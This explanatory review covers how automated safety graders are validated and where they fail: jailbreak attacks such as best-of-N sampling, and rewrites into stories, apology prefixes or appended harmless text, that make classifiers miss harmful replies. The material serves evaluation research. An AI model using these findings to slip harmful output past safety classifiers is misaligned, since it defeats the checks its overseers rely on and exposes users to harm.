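# Declaring and enforcing the validity domain of automated safety evaluators

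## What does it mean to say that a safety grader has been validated?

An automated safety grader is a program or language model that decides whether the output of another AI system is harmful or complies with a stated policy. Researchers also call it a judge, an evaluator or an autograder, and the system whose outputs it scores is the judged model. Developers use graders because there are too many outputs for people to read. A single study of attacks on chatbots can produce thousands of replies, and a public product produces far more. Developers usually justify trusting a grader with a validation study, in which they compare its verdicts with human judgments on a few hundred examples and report a figure such as 90% agreement. That figure is evidence of how well the grader matches human judgment on those examples and others like them, but it is weaker evidence, or none, when the replies come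 from a newer model or are in another language, or when the definition of harm is stricter.

A grader's validity domain, or range for short, is the set of conditions for which the evidence holds. A developer can write the range down in a declaration, test where it ends, watch whether new material still falls inside it, and withhold verdicts on material that does not. The alternative is silent reuse, which means applying the grader outside its range without a new check and without telling anyone. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the writing style could make several graders miss more harmful text, and they asked for "clearer applicability domains".

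### Kinds of grader and where their verdicts go

The simplest grader is a rule. Early studies of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help it would normally refuse, counted an attack as a success whenever the reply did not open with a stock refusal phrase. Such a rule takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that it is a poor measure of harm, because a reply can avoid refusing and still give an attacker nothing useful. Rules work better for checking mechanical events. In the 2026 system card (the safety document published with a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a software-exploitation test in which deterministic checkers confirm how far each exploit got.

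A trained classifier is a model fitted to labelled examples. HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, includes one. Its developers fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 13B to take a description of a harmful behaviour and a reply, and classify whether the reply is an instance of that behaviour.

The third kind is a general-purpose language model with a rubric (written scoring instructions). Under the rubric of StrongREJECT, another jailbreak test, refusals score zero, and every other reply gets a score that combines ratings of how convincing and how specific it is. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that, on a scale from 0 to 1, string matching overestimated human harm scores by 0.48 on average, while this rubric overestimated them by 0.01. The distinction between classifiers and rubric graders has since become less clear. The models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard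 technical report* (2025) were specially trained to label content, but they apply whatever policy the user supplies, so one grader can be used with any number of criteria.

Graders are used most visibly in benchmarks. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) runs five safety tests on 24 models. A language model scores four of the tests, and the fifth uses multiple-choice answers. Graders also count successes in red-teaming, the organised attempt to break a model's safeguards, and some of the attack programs covered in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) use the grader's score to search for better prompts. Graders inform release decisions too. Anthropic lists automated evaluations among the evidence for its risk assessments, along with expert red-teaming and trials with human participants. Graders also filter live traffic. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic runs a probe (a small classifier that reads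 the model's internal activations) over all traffic. Whatever the probe flags as related to cybersecurity goes to a larger trained classifier, which takes the probe's result into account when deciding whether to block the conversation.

### How a validation study works

In *JailbreakBench*, a study that others have reused many times, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) collected 200 jailbreak prompts and the replies to them. Three experts labelled each pair as harmful or not, agreeing about 95% of the time, and their majority vote became the reference label for judging whether a grader's verdict was right. The researchers then added 100 harmless examples that superficially resemble harmful ones, to catch graders that react to alarming words. Eiras and colleagues counted 110 harmful and 190 harmless items among the 300. Chao and colleagues ran six graders on the items and compared the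 verdicts with the labels.

Several measures come out of such a comparison. Accuracy, which many papers call agreement, is the share of items on which grader and reference label match. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that the grader flags, and specificity the share of truly harmless outputs that it passes; papers often give the complements, the false negative rate and the false positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful. Prevalence describes the material rather than the grader: it is the share of truly harmful outputs among everything graded. Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for luck,

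$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that would arise if the grader and the humans gave out their verdicts independently, each at their own overall rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

The table gives the results of Chao and colleagues. The precision and kappa columns follow from their error rates and the 110–190 split.

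| Grader | Kind | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | Rule | 56.0% | 90.9% | 35.8% | 45% | 0.22 |
| HarmBench | Trained classifier | 78.3% | 87.3% | 73.2% | 65% | 0.56 |
| Llama Guard | Trained classifier | 72.0% | 39.1% | 91.0% | 72% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Trained classifier | 87.7% | 89.1% | 86.8% | 80% | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | Language model with rubric | 90.3% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 84% | 0.80 |
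| Llama-3-70B | Language model with rubric | 90.7% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 83% | 0.81 |

Accuracy alone would be misleading here. Passing every item without a grader would be 63% accurate, because 190 of the 300 items are harmless. The rule is less accurate than that. Llama Guard is 72% accurate but misses six in ten harmful outputs.

Overall agreement with human labels becomes a weaker test of a grader as harmful items get rarer. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case from outside safety, in which language models checked a grammar benchmark where about 5.5% of the items were faulty. The models that had to pick one sentence of each pair agreed with the human majority on 94–95% of items, slightly more than a panel of five people did, but found only 9–20% of the faulty ones. A single human judge found 47%. In safety grading, *Adversarial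 Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) includes a small pilot in which a grader matched the human labels for task success on 36 of 54 items (66.7%), the same score a grader would get by always giving the most common answer.

The choice of sample therefore matters as much as the grader. A random sample of a well-behaved model's replies consists mostly of refusals, so it provides little evidence about hard cases. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, deliberately over-sampled replies that complied or half-complied. On the harder of the two boundaries checked, kappa was 0.61 between grader and human, and 0.56 between two humans on a smaller set. The human figure is needed to interpret the 0.61, which would otherwise look mediocre. Over-sampling also makes the prevalence in the sample artificial, so any accuracy or precision computed on it does not apply to the mix of replies found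 in use.

A grader's error rates also vary between studies. Chao and colleagues found that a snapshot of GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10.0% of harmless items and missed 9.1% of harmful ones. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reported rates of 4.8% and 13.2% for the same snapshot. The later check used only 100 items, so chance probably explains part of the difference, but neither pair of rates is a fixed property of GPT-4.

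### What the range consists of

A grader's validity domain is the set of inputs, criteria, grader settings and uses for which there is evidence that people can rely on its verdicts. Its verdicts may well be right outside that domain, but nobody has checked them there.

Some dimensions of a grader's validated range describe the text to be graded. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit of graders under attack, distinguishes the model being judged, since each has its own writing style; the method used to elicit the output, since some attacks produce garbled text; and the topic, since subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence. Language is another dimension. Mu compared six graders on two sets of human labels and warned that the ranking might not hold in other languages, because both sets were in English. Length and format are also dimensions, given what Eiras and colleagues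 found about style.

The criterion is easier to overlook, because two graders can both output "harmful" under different definitions. In Mu's comparison, one grader counts indirect, incomplete or fictionalised help as a successful jailbreak, while StrongREJECT gives more weight to specific and convincing answers. The reference labels also depend on the criterion. One of Mu's datasets has a middle category, "partially successful", which Mu counted as success. Evidence gathered under one criterion does not carry over to another, and *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) is unusually careful about this. The paper had a human validation study for its main grader. When it added the StrongREJECT rubric, it noted that the study had not directly validated the rubric, and it kept the rubric's scores as a separate, corroborating outcome instead of merging the two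 into one ground truth.

A validation also applies to a specific grader, defined by its exact model, prompt, threshold and sampling settings. The MUSE researchers identify theirs by model name and a code for the prompt version, which is about the least that lets anyone tell later whether the grader in use is the one that passed the check. A harder case is ExploitGym, a test in Anthropic's system card, where a judge confirms that each successful exploit used the intended software flaw. The judge is always the same model as the one under evaluation. Anthropic says the check was "validated against expert-audited trajectories", but the grader changes with each new model evaluated, and a validation done with one model as judge does not automatically cover the next. This setup needs particular care because *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites evidence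 that graders tend to score outputs from their own model family more highly.

The last dimension is the decision that the score is used to make. A grader can be good enough to rank two models but too crude to estimate how often either causes harm. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI says it built its benchmarks from difficult cases and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Educational testing has long treated validity as a property of how a score is used, and that view also fits safety graders.

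### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a grader was checked on and the inputs it now grades. We write $x$ for an output together with its prompt, and $y$ for its correct label, harmful or harmless.

In an input shift, the mix of texts $P(x)$ changes while the correct label for any given text stays the same. This happens when the grader judges a new model's outputs or when a new attack is used. The grader's sensitivity and specificity may then rise or fall, and measuring the change requires new labels.

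A shift in what counts as harmful changes $P(y \mid x)$ because the same text can now have a different correct label. For users it believes are under 18, OpenAI applies stricter thresholds on topics including sexual content, emotional reliance and eating disorders. A reply that is acceptable for an adult can therefore be a violation for a teenager, and a grader validated on the adult policy would consistently pass it. The old reference labels can't be used to detect this error because they encode the old policy. Whether a grader follows a new definition when given one has to be tested, so *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tests graders under several definitions of safety. OpenAI also warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with current ones because policies, graders and datasets have all changed.

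A prevalence shift changes only $P(y)$, the share of harmful outputs. Harmful texts look as they did before, harmless ones too, and there are simply more or fewer of each. Sensitivity and specificity stay put, but precision does not:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sens} \cdot \pi}{\text{sens} \cdot \pi + (1 - \text{spec})(1 - \pi)}$$

with $\pi$ for prevalence. Take a grader with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, and 1,000 outputs from a red-teaming exercise in which 30% are harmful. The grader flags 270 of the 300 harmful outputs and, by mistake, 70 of the 700 harmless ones. Precision is 270 out of 340, about 79%. Now give the same grader 1,000 outputs of which 2% are harmful. It flags 18 of the 20 harmful outputs and 98 of the 980 harmless ones, and precision drops to 18 out of 116, about 16%.

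The grader's behaviour has not changed, and its accuracy is 90% both times, but kappa falls from 0.77 to 0.24. Whether the grader is still within its useful range depends on the decision it informs. It still works as a first screen, because a person who reads the 116 flagged outputs will find 18 of the 20 harmful ones. It is a poor measure of how often the model misbehaves, because it flags 11.6% of outputs when only 2% are harmful. The false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5% to bring precision back to 79% at the lower prevalence, with sensitivity unchanged.

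Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, compared a grader for overconfident medical answers with a panel of physicians. Of 120 answers, the panel's majority called 6.7% unsafe and the grader called 44% unsafe. The grader missed none of the unsafe answers, but its precision was 15%. So few unsafe answers gave almost no information about sensitivity, so Afrasyab had the physicians label 72 more, chosen for degraded inputs and for prompts likely to produce unsafe replies, without regard to any grader's verdict. The grader caught all six that the majority called unsafe, though the confidence interval for its sensitivity reached down to 61%, and its specificity was 0.55. If half the answers had been unsafe, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 69%, and the grader might have seemed decent. A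 second grader scored 3,534 of the answers that the first had scored and agreed with it on 67% of them, for a kappa of 0.19. With the second grader, the measured benefit of a safety prompt fell from 24.7 percentage points to 13.1. Afrasyab concluded that such scores support claims about the direction of an effect but not about absolute rates.

One remedy, which requires only arithmetic, is to report precision at the prevalence expected in use. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misconduct before it happens, reports precision at 8% prevalence. None of the models tested met what the paper calls a lenient bar of at most 25% of misconduct missed and at least 70% precision. At 8% prevalence, a monitor that catches exactly 75% of misconduct meets that bar only if it flags fewer than 3% of harmless cases.

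## What happened when graders were reused on inputs they had not been checked on?

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether graders validated on fixed test sets still work on the unusual text that jailbreak attacks produce. The researchers had people label the outputs of real attacks and compared four graders' judgments with those labels.

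### Graders of jailbreaks: the "Coin Flip" audit

The four graders were the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The researchers drew 100 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench's test set and sent them to four models with public weights and between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used five attack methods. One repeats the plain request many times, one has a second language model reword it, and one, called best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 randomly altered copies. The other two search automatically for text to add to the request, one of them guided by a grader's score.

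People rated each reply from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and replies rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. The scale measures willingness to comply, so a reply whose instructions would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies, and paid labellers who had passed a ten-item quiz labelled the other 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the paid labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless verdicts.

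The researchers first ran a fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT grader over all the attacks' outputs and gave people only the replies it flagged, so these 6,642 replies are not a random sample. Most attack attempts end in a refusal, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. People rated 1,437 of the flagged replies (22%) harmful, so nearly four in five were harmless by the human standard. (The paper gives 78% for the harmful group because it swaps the two percentages, and in one place it puts the total at 6,442.) These shares depend on how many replies the researchers labelled from each attack and model, so 22% is not StrongREJECT's precision in any particular study, but it is far lower than a reader of a published success rate would assume.

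To test the other four graders, the researchers took 2,746 of the replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pair of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests, and 58% of the time on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's replies to the same kind of request. Over the whole set, three of the graders had accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%.

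A badly placed threshold could produce results like these even if the underlying scores were good, so the researchers also computed the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, and random guessing gives 0.5. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so moving the threshold would have helped little.

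The graders' near-chance accuracy applies only to the outputs that StrongREJECT flagged. Nobody labelled the refusals and irrelevant replies that it passed, which are mostly easy cases. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 5% of an attack's outputs, and another grader is right on half of those and 99% of the rest. That grader is about 97% accurate overall but would score near chance in this audit. The AUROC figures are probably too low for the same reason, because the harmless replies that are easiest to tell from harmful ones are missing. The audit also largely leaves out harms that the graders miss, because no person looked at harmful text that StrongREJECT passed. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the graders' developers did not all define harm as the labellers did.

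The flagged outputs are nonetheless the ones that determine a published success rate. Evaluations normally count a request as broken if the grader flags any one of the replies to it. If a grader wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

With $f$ at one in 10,000 and $n$ at 10,000, this comes to 63%, even if the model never produces anything harmful. Best-of-N sampling is therefore especially exposed to grader errors. In the opening comparison of *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the grader's precision. This correction is rough and can't add back successes the grader missed. The researchers also advise collecting several flagged replies for each request before counting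 the attack on it as a success, instead of stopping at the first.

The researchers did not rescore the results of earlier papers, so the audit shows how a ranking of attacks can go wrong but not how many published rankings did. It also leaves out models with special defences. The researchers expect graders to do worse on some of these, such as models whose defence is to produce garbled text when a conversation turns harmful.

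Asking several graders and trusting them when they agree is an obvious remedy, and the researchers tested it with what they call a Judge Concordance score. For an output $x$, let $p_x$ be the share of graders that call it harmful. Then

$$S_{JC}(x) = 1 - H(p_x), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $H$ is the binary entropy, a measure of how evenly the votes split. With four graders, a unanimous vote scores 1, a three-to-one vote 0.19 and a tie 0. The researchers averaged the score for each of the 100 requests and compared it with the graders' accuracy on that request. Agreement did not reliably go with accuracy, and on several requests the graders were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Low concordance can still direct human reviewers to ambiguous items, but high concordance is no substitute for human labels.

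ReliableBench, one of two datasets the audit also produced, keeps the 41 requests on which the graders did best. This raises their average accuracy to 70%, from 57% according to the text or 53% according to a figure caption. Part of that gain is luck, because the researchers selected the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, though they found that the pattern held broadly across models and attacks. ReliableBench narrows the range of inputs without changing the graders, which still get three in ten of the remaining items wrong.

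JudgeStressTest does the reverse, collecting 971 outputs that at most one of the four graders judged correctly. To see whether such items are hard for graders in general, the researchers set aside each grader in turn and checked how it did on the items that all the others had got wrong. Three of the graders were right on only 17% to 30% of those items. The graders' mistakes overlap heavily, which explains why a vote among them helps so little.

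### Toxicity scores that changed: Perspective API

A grader can also end up outside its validated range when its owner changes it, even if the texts it scores stay the same. Perspective API is a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that has scored short texts for toxicity since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The service grew out of a project with Wikimedia, and news publishers built it into their comment systems.

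Researchers applied the Perspective API much more widely. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 61 used it to grade language models or prompts in safety tests, 50 to measure online discussion, and 29 to filter training data. Guidance on thresholds existed for particular tasks and collections of text, but later researchers often chose their own thresholds and did not report them. Some used the toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility without saying that these differ from toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite a check by Gervais and colleagues (2025), which compared the scores with human codes for incivility in tweets from the US Congress. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33, on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity and gives a perfect grader 1.

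Jigsaw also retrained the model without always announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) showed the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring old texts, starting with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences for testing whether a language model continues a text in a toxic way. Its developers had published it with Perspective scores from before September 2020, when 21,744 of the prompts counted as toxic. In February 2023, 11,676 did, a drop of 46% by these counts, though the paper reports 49%. About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way. The developers had picked the sentences so that each quarter of the toxicity scale held 25,000, but after rescoring the top quarter held 5,228.

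HELM, a general benchmark of language models, used these prompts and the same service, and kept the score each model received when it was added. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models in April 2023, about six months after HELM began, the share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the old scores still identified them fairly well.

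New research had also reused old scores. The paper introducing UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, compared its results with scores for competing methods taken from a 2021 paper. A few months after publication, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same UDDIA outputs. Their expected maximum toxicity, which is the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt, averaged over prompts, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Once the competing methods were rescored too, UDDIA looked worse relative to them than it had in the published comparison.

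Pozzobon and colleagues compared two versions of the grader with each other rather than with fresh human labels, so their results do not show that the newer scores were less accurate. Slurs and coded language change, which is a good reason to retrain a toxicity model. The error was treating scores from different dates as measurements on one scale. They advise anyone running such a benchmark to keep a fixed control set, rescore it whenever they add a new model, and rescore every model if the control scores have changed.

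Hartmann and colleagues describe another problem, which rescoring would not reveal. Developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data or to label training examples, then used it again to grade the resulting models. Perspective over-flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs, for instance. A model that has learned the same bias from filtered data can score well because its errors match the grader's.

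Perspective will stay active until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not offer direct help with migration. After that, nobody will be able to rescore an old result or put a new model on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which preserves a record for those texts only. They also credit Jigsaw with documenting Perspective more openly than most companies document such products, which makes its failures easier to find than those of its closed competitors.

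### A retired grader and its replacements: TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from models. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) graded the answers by hand. They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to label answers true or false so that later users would not have to grade by hand. They trained it on about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 model answers that humans had labeled. To estimate how well it would grade answers from a new family of models, they trained it on all families but one and tested it on the one left out.

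GPT-judge's headline accuracy was 90–96%, but the full results include 83.1% for the smallest GPT-Neo model and 79.8% for GPT-3 when prompted to write long-form answers. Calling every one of those long-form answers false would have been right 64.3% of the time. Lin and colleagues reported that GPT-judge did poorly on answers of several sentences and tended to misclassify qualified ones. In one of their examples, it marked as false an accurate explanation of why astronauts on the space station feel weightless. They wrote that GPT-judge was meant only for the TruthfulQA questions and that human evaluation should remain the gold standard.

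Others then applied GPT-judge to newer models. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) reports retraining it from the published data and using it on Alpaca, a later model trained to follow instructions, "in line with previous work". This was a milder case of reuse than those involving Perspective, because the questions were the same and GPT-judge was meant for grading new models. The risk was that models trained to follow instructions can write long answers. In a later study by Sun, ordinary answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 554 characters, which is closer to the long-form answers on which GPT-judge did worst than to the short ones that made up most of its training set.

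The grader became unavailable when OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models and every fine-tuned copy of them. The research institute AllenAI trained a substitute on the open model Llama 2 7B, published its validation results, and stated on the model's page that the model was only for TruthfulQA and might fail on new prompts. *TruthFlow* (2025), which proposes a way to make models more truthful, instead used GPT-4 with a written prompt, arguing that explicit instructions let GPT-4 judge objectively. Papers could therefore report "truthfulness on TruthfulQA" from three graders with different error rates.

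Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, shows how much the choice of grader can matter. The study tested several ways to make a model more truthful while it writes, including a small trained adapter that adjusts the model's choice of words. The table gives the scores that replacement graders assigned to ordinary answers and to answers written with the adapter.

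| Grader and prompt | Ordinary answers | With the adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B with the default prompt | 59 | 60 | +1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with a rubric | 83 | 80 | −3 |
| Qwen 235B | 70 | 49 | −21 |

The first two differences are compatible, because Sun calculates that even the full 817 questions can't reliably reveal a two-point effect. Noise of that size can't explain the 21-point drop. A researcher using the Llama grader would report that the adapter makes little difference, while one using the Qwen grader would report that it does serious damage. Changing the prompt also moved the score for ordinary answers from 59 to 83 in this table, although Sun's text puts the effect of wording at 7 points. Comparing graders shows that a gain measured with one is weak evidence of a gain under another, but it can't establish which grader is right.

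Some researchers now avoid the grader altogether. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* recommends a version in which the model picks one of two given answers, so no grader has to interpret free text. This removes the grader's errors, but it tests whether a model can recognise a true answer, not whether it can write one.

### An unstated setting: the Japanese evaluation software

In September 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute released its AI Safety Evaluation Environment, or aisev, as free open-source software. Japan AISI (2026) describes it as a way to put the institute's guides on evaluation and red-teaming into practice. The software uses a language model to grade the tested model's answers as pass or fail.

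Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable word. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) found that aisev called its grader without setting a temperature, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied. When Tamba ran the same items 20 times, the verdicts on items near the border between pass and fail disagreed up to about 50% of the time, which is roughly as inconsistent as a two-way verdict can be. A validation study of the same model at temperature 0 would not have covered the grader that aisev ran, and a user who checked only the model's name would not have noticed the difference.

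Setting the temperature to 0 helped, but in 690 calls to models from two providers, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed under the strictest settings. Anthropic has since deprecated the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so users of those models cannot apply this partial fix. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automated marking for programming coursework, used OpenAI's models to mark the work of 23 students five times. With GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, 65.2% of the students got the same total every time. With GPT-5, which did not allow a temperature below 1, only 13.0% did, and totals for the same work differed by up to 5 points. The models also differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

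How much random variation in a grader's verdicts matters depends on what the verdicts are used for. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test in which a grader scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of scores for one reply rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores ranked the replies equally well at every temperature, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. The replies came from three widely separated levels, which makes ranking them fairly easy. Random variation largely averages out when someone compares two models over many items, but not when a single run decides whether a system passes. Tamba warns that an evaluation reported from a single run can present noise as a safety property. Tamba's study doesn't overturn a particular published result, and because it concentrates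 on borderline items, it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary verdict would flip.

### How the conditions of a check get lost

Researchers who need a grader usually look for one that others have used and that has a good agreement figure, both of which they can report in one sentence of a methods section. The TruthfulQA paper gives GPT-judge's figure of 90–96% in its introduction, but the table of long answers that GPT-judge got wrong is in an appendix. Each later paper that repeats the name and the figure makes the grader look better established, even though nobody has checked it on anything new. Hartmann and colleagues describe this process for Perspective: benchmarks adopted it, its wide use made results comparable, and that comparability became a reason to keep using it after its problems were known.

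When the conditions a grader was checked under no longer hold, the later study shows no visible sign of it. The grader still returns a verdict in the usual format for garbled text, for a long answer or after an unannounced update. In the Perspective and TruthfulQA cases, the discrepancy appeared only when someone graded the same texts again with another version or another grader. In the "Coin Flip" audit, finding it took thousands of human labels.

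Developers can make it easier to keep using a grader under the conditions in which it was checked. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user), uses a grader with public, fixed weights, so no company can update or retire it. The paper warns that the grading prompts were tuned for two particular models and may agree less well with human labels on others. Its developers also released 1,000 transcripts with their graders' verdicts to help people adapt a new grader. A grader tuned on these verdicts will reproduce the old graders' mistakes as well as their good judgments, so it still needs to be checked against human labels.

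Many current graders lack even a stable name. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI offers its moderation service under a label ending in "latest", and that the model behind this label may change. Open models such as Llama Guard have fixed weights, but they take their definition of harm from a prompt, and few people track prompt versions. EleutherAI's widely used evaluation software offers a partial solution. It gives every test a version number, which contributors must raise whenever a change breaks comparison with earlier scores.

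## Which changes in the input or the rule make a grader unreliable?

When a grader fails on new material, several things have usually changed at once. The "Coin Flip" audit, for instance, tested graders on new attacks, new models and odd wording together. Controlled experiments change one thing at a time, which makes it easier to tell what affected the verdicts.

### Wording that leaves the harm unchanged

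Eiras and colleagues took 100 labelled JailbreakBench items, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each reply as a bulleted list, a news report or a story. People then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels, and the new labels matched the old ones on at least 99% of items in every style. Since rewriting the replies had not changed whether they were harmful, a reliable grader should have given the same verdicts. The table shows how four open safety classifiers did on the original replies and on the stories.

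| Grader | Harmful replies missed: original | Harmful replies missed: story | Harmless replies flagged: original | Harmless replies flagged: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Three of the four graders became more lenient on stories, missing more harmful replies and wrongly flagging fewer harmless ones. These changes partly cancel in overall accuracy. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy fell only from 83% to 75%, while its misses tripled. The news style doubled that classifier's misses, to 24%, but hardly affected the other graders' misses, and bulleted lists slightly raised accuracy for all four. Testing a grader on one style is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another. With only 50 harmful items, each one changes the miss rate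 by two percentage points, so the smallest differences in the table reflect a single reply.

The same study also put harmless text before and after each reply, leaving any harmful content in place. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four graders on the original replies, then missed all 50 harmful ones. The HarmBench classifier missed only 12%, but it missed 94% when the researchers appended a long enough harmless passage. The graders' ranking on the original replies did not predict their ranking after this change.

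Superficial cues also affect graders that compare two replies. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 general-purpose models from five families, asking each which of two replies was safer or whether they tied. In one test, the grader compared a reply with an altered copy, for instance one that opened with an apology claiming the chatbot couldn't answer. The full harmful answer still followed, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nonetheless preferred the apologetic copy almost every time, with a net preference of up to 98%. Command R preferred the original by a net 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

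Comparing near-identical replies is an artificial test, because a small cue can decide the verdict when nothing else differs. So Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also compared replies from two different models, altering all of one model's replies. Adding an apology changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the replies changed it by up to 29 points. Made-up citations lowered it by up to 8 points, while padding replies without changing their meaning made little difference.

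A model that apologises before complying could therefore look safer than one that complies without apology. An ordinary validation study may miss this, because a grader that only detects apologies will agree well with the human labels if most of the safe replies in the labelled set contain one. Majority votes among three graders chosen for their opposing biases reduced the problem, but some sensitivity to apologies and order remained.

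A grader's reliability also varies with the subject of the reply, though this comparison is less controlled because changing the subject changes the text. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that language models were unreliable at spotting safety problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance, and better at recognising overt harm such as violence. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's data, every grader agreed with people on fewer than 60% of comparisons about self-harm, while the best grader reached 78% on child sexual abuse material.

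### Newer judged models and unseen questions

A grader trained on the outputs of today's models will soon have to grade the outputs of later ones. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects accuracy on olympiad-style maths problems and a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. These questions have known answers, so the study did not need human labels. The grader saw one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one.

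The researchers sorted nine answering models into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of the maths problems, and a strong group, which solved 42–50%. The strong models were mostly newer, so the two groups stand in for old and new models. They then trained graders on answers from one group or the other, starting from three open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. If $A_e(J_t)$ is the accuracy on answers of type $e$ of a grader trained on answers of type $t$, their main measures are

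$$\text{future-proofing} = A_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{old}}) - A_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{old}})$$

$$\text{refresh advantage} = A_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{new}}) - A_{\text{new}}(J_{\text{old}})$$

$$\text{backward compatibility} = A_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{new}}) - A_{\text{old}}(J_{\text{old}})$$

On the maths problems, every grader trained on old answers did worse on new ones, whatever the training method (negative future-proofing). The refresh advantage, the gain from retraining on new answers, was always positive and reached 7.6 percentage points for the largest grader. Backward compatibility was close to zero, so graders trained on new answers did about as well on old answers as graders trained on the old ones, and some did better. Developers can therefore retrain a grader on newer outputs and lose little accuracy on older ones.

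The match between the answers a grader was trained on and the answers it grades evidently matters in its own right. In all but one case, the graders trained on new answers did worse on old answers than on new ones. If the drop on new answers occurred only because better models make subtler mistakes, these graders should have done better on the old answers.

Nearly all the graders also did worse on questions missing from their training data than on new answers to questions they had trained on, and the largest grader had the biggest drops. A grader trained on a benchmark's questions may therefore do better on that benchmark than it would on new questions.

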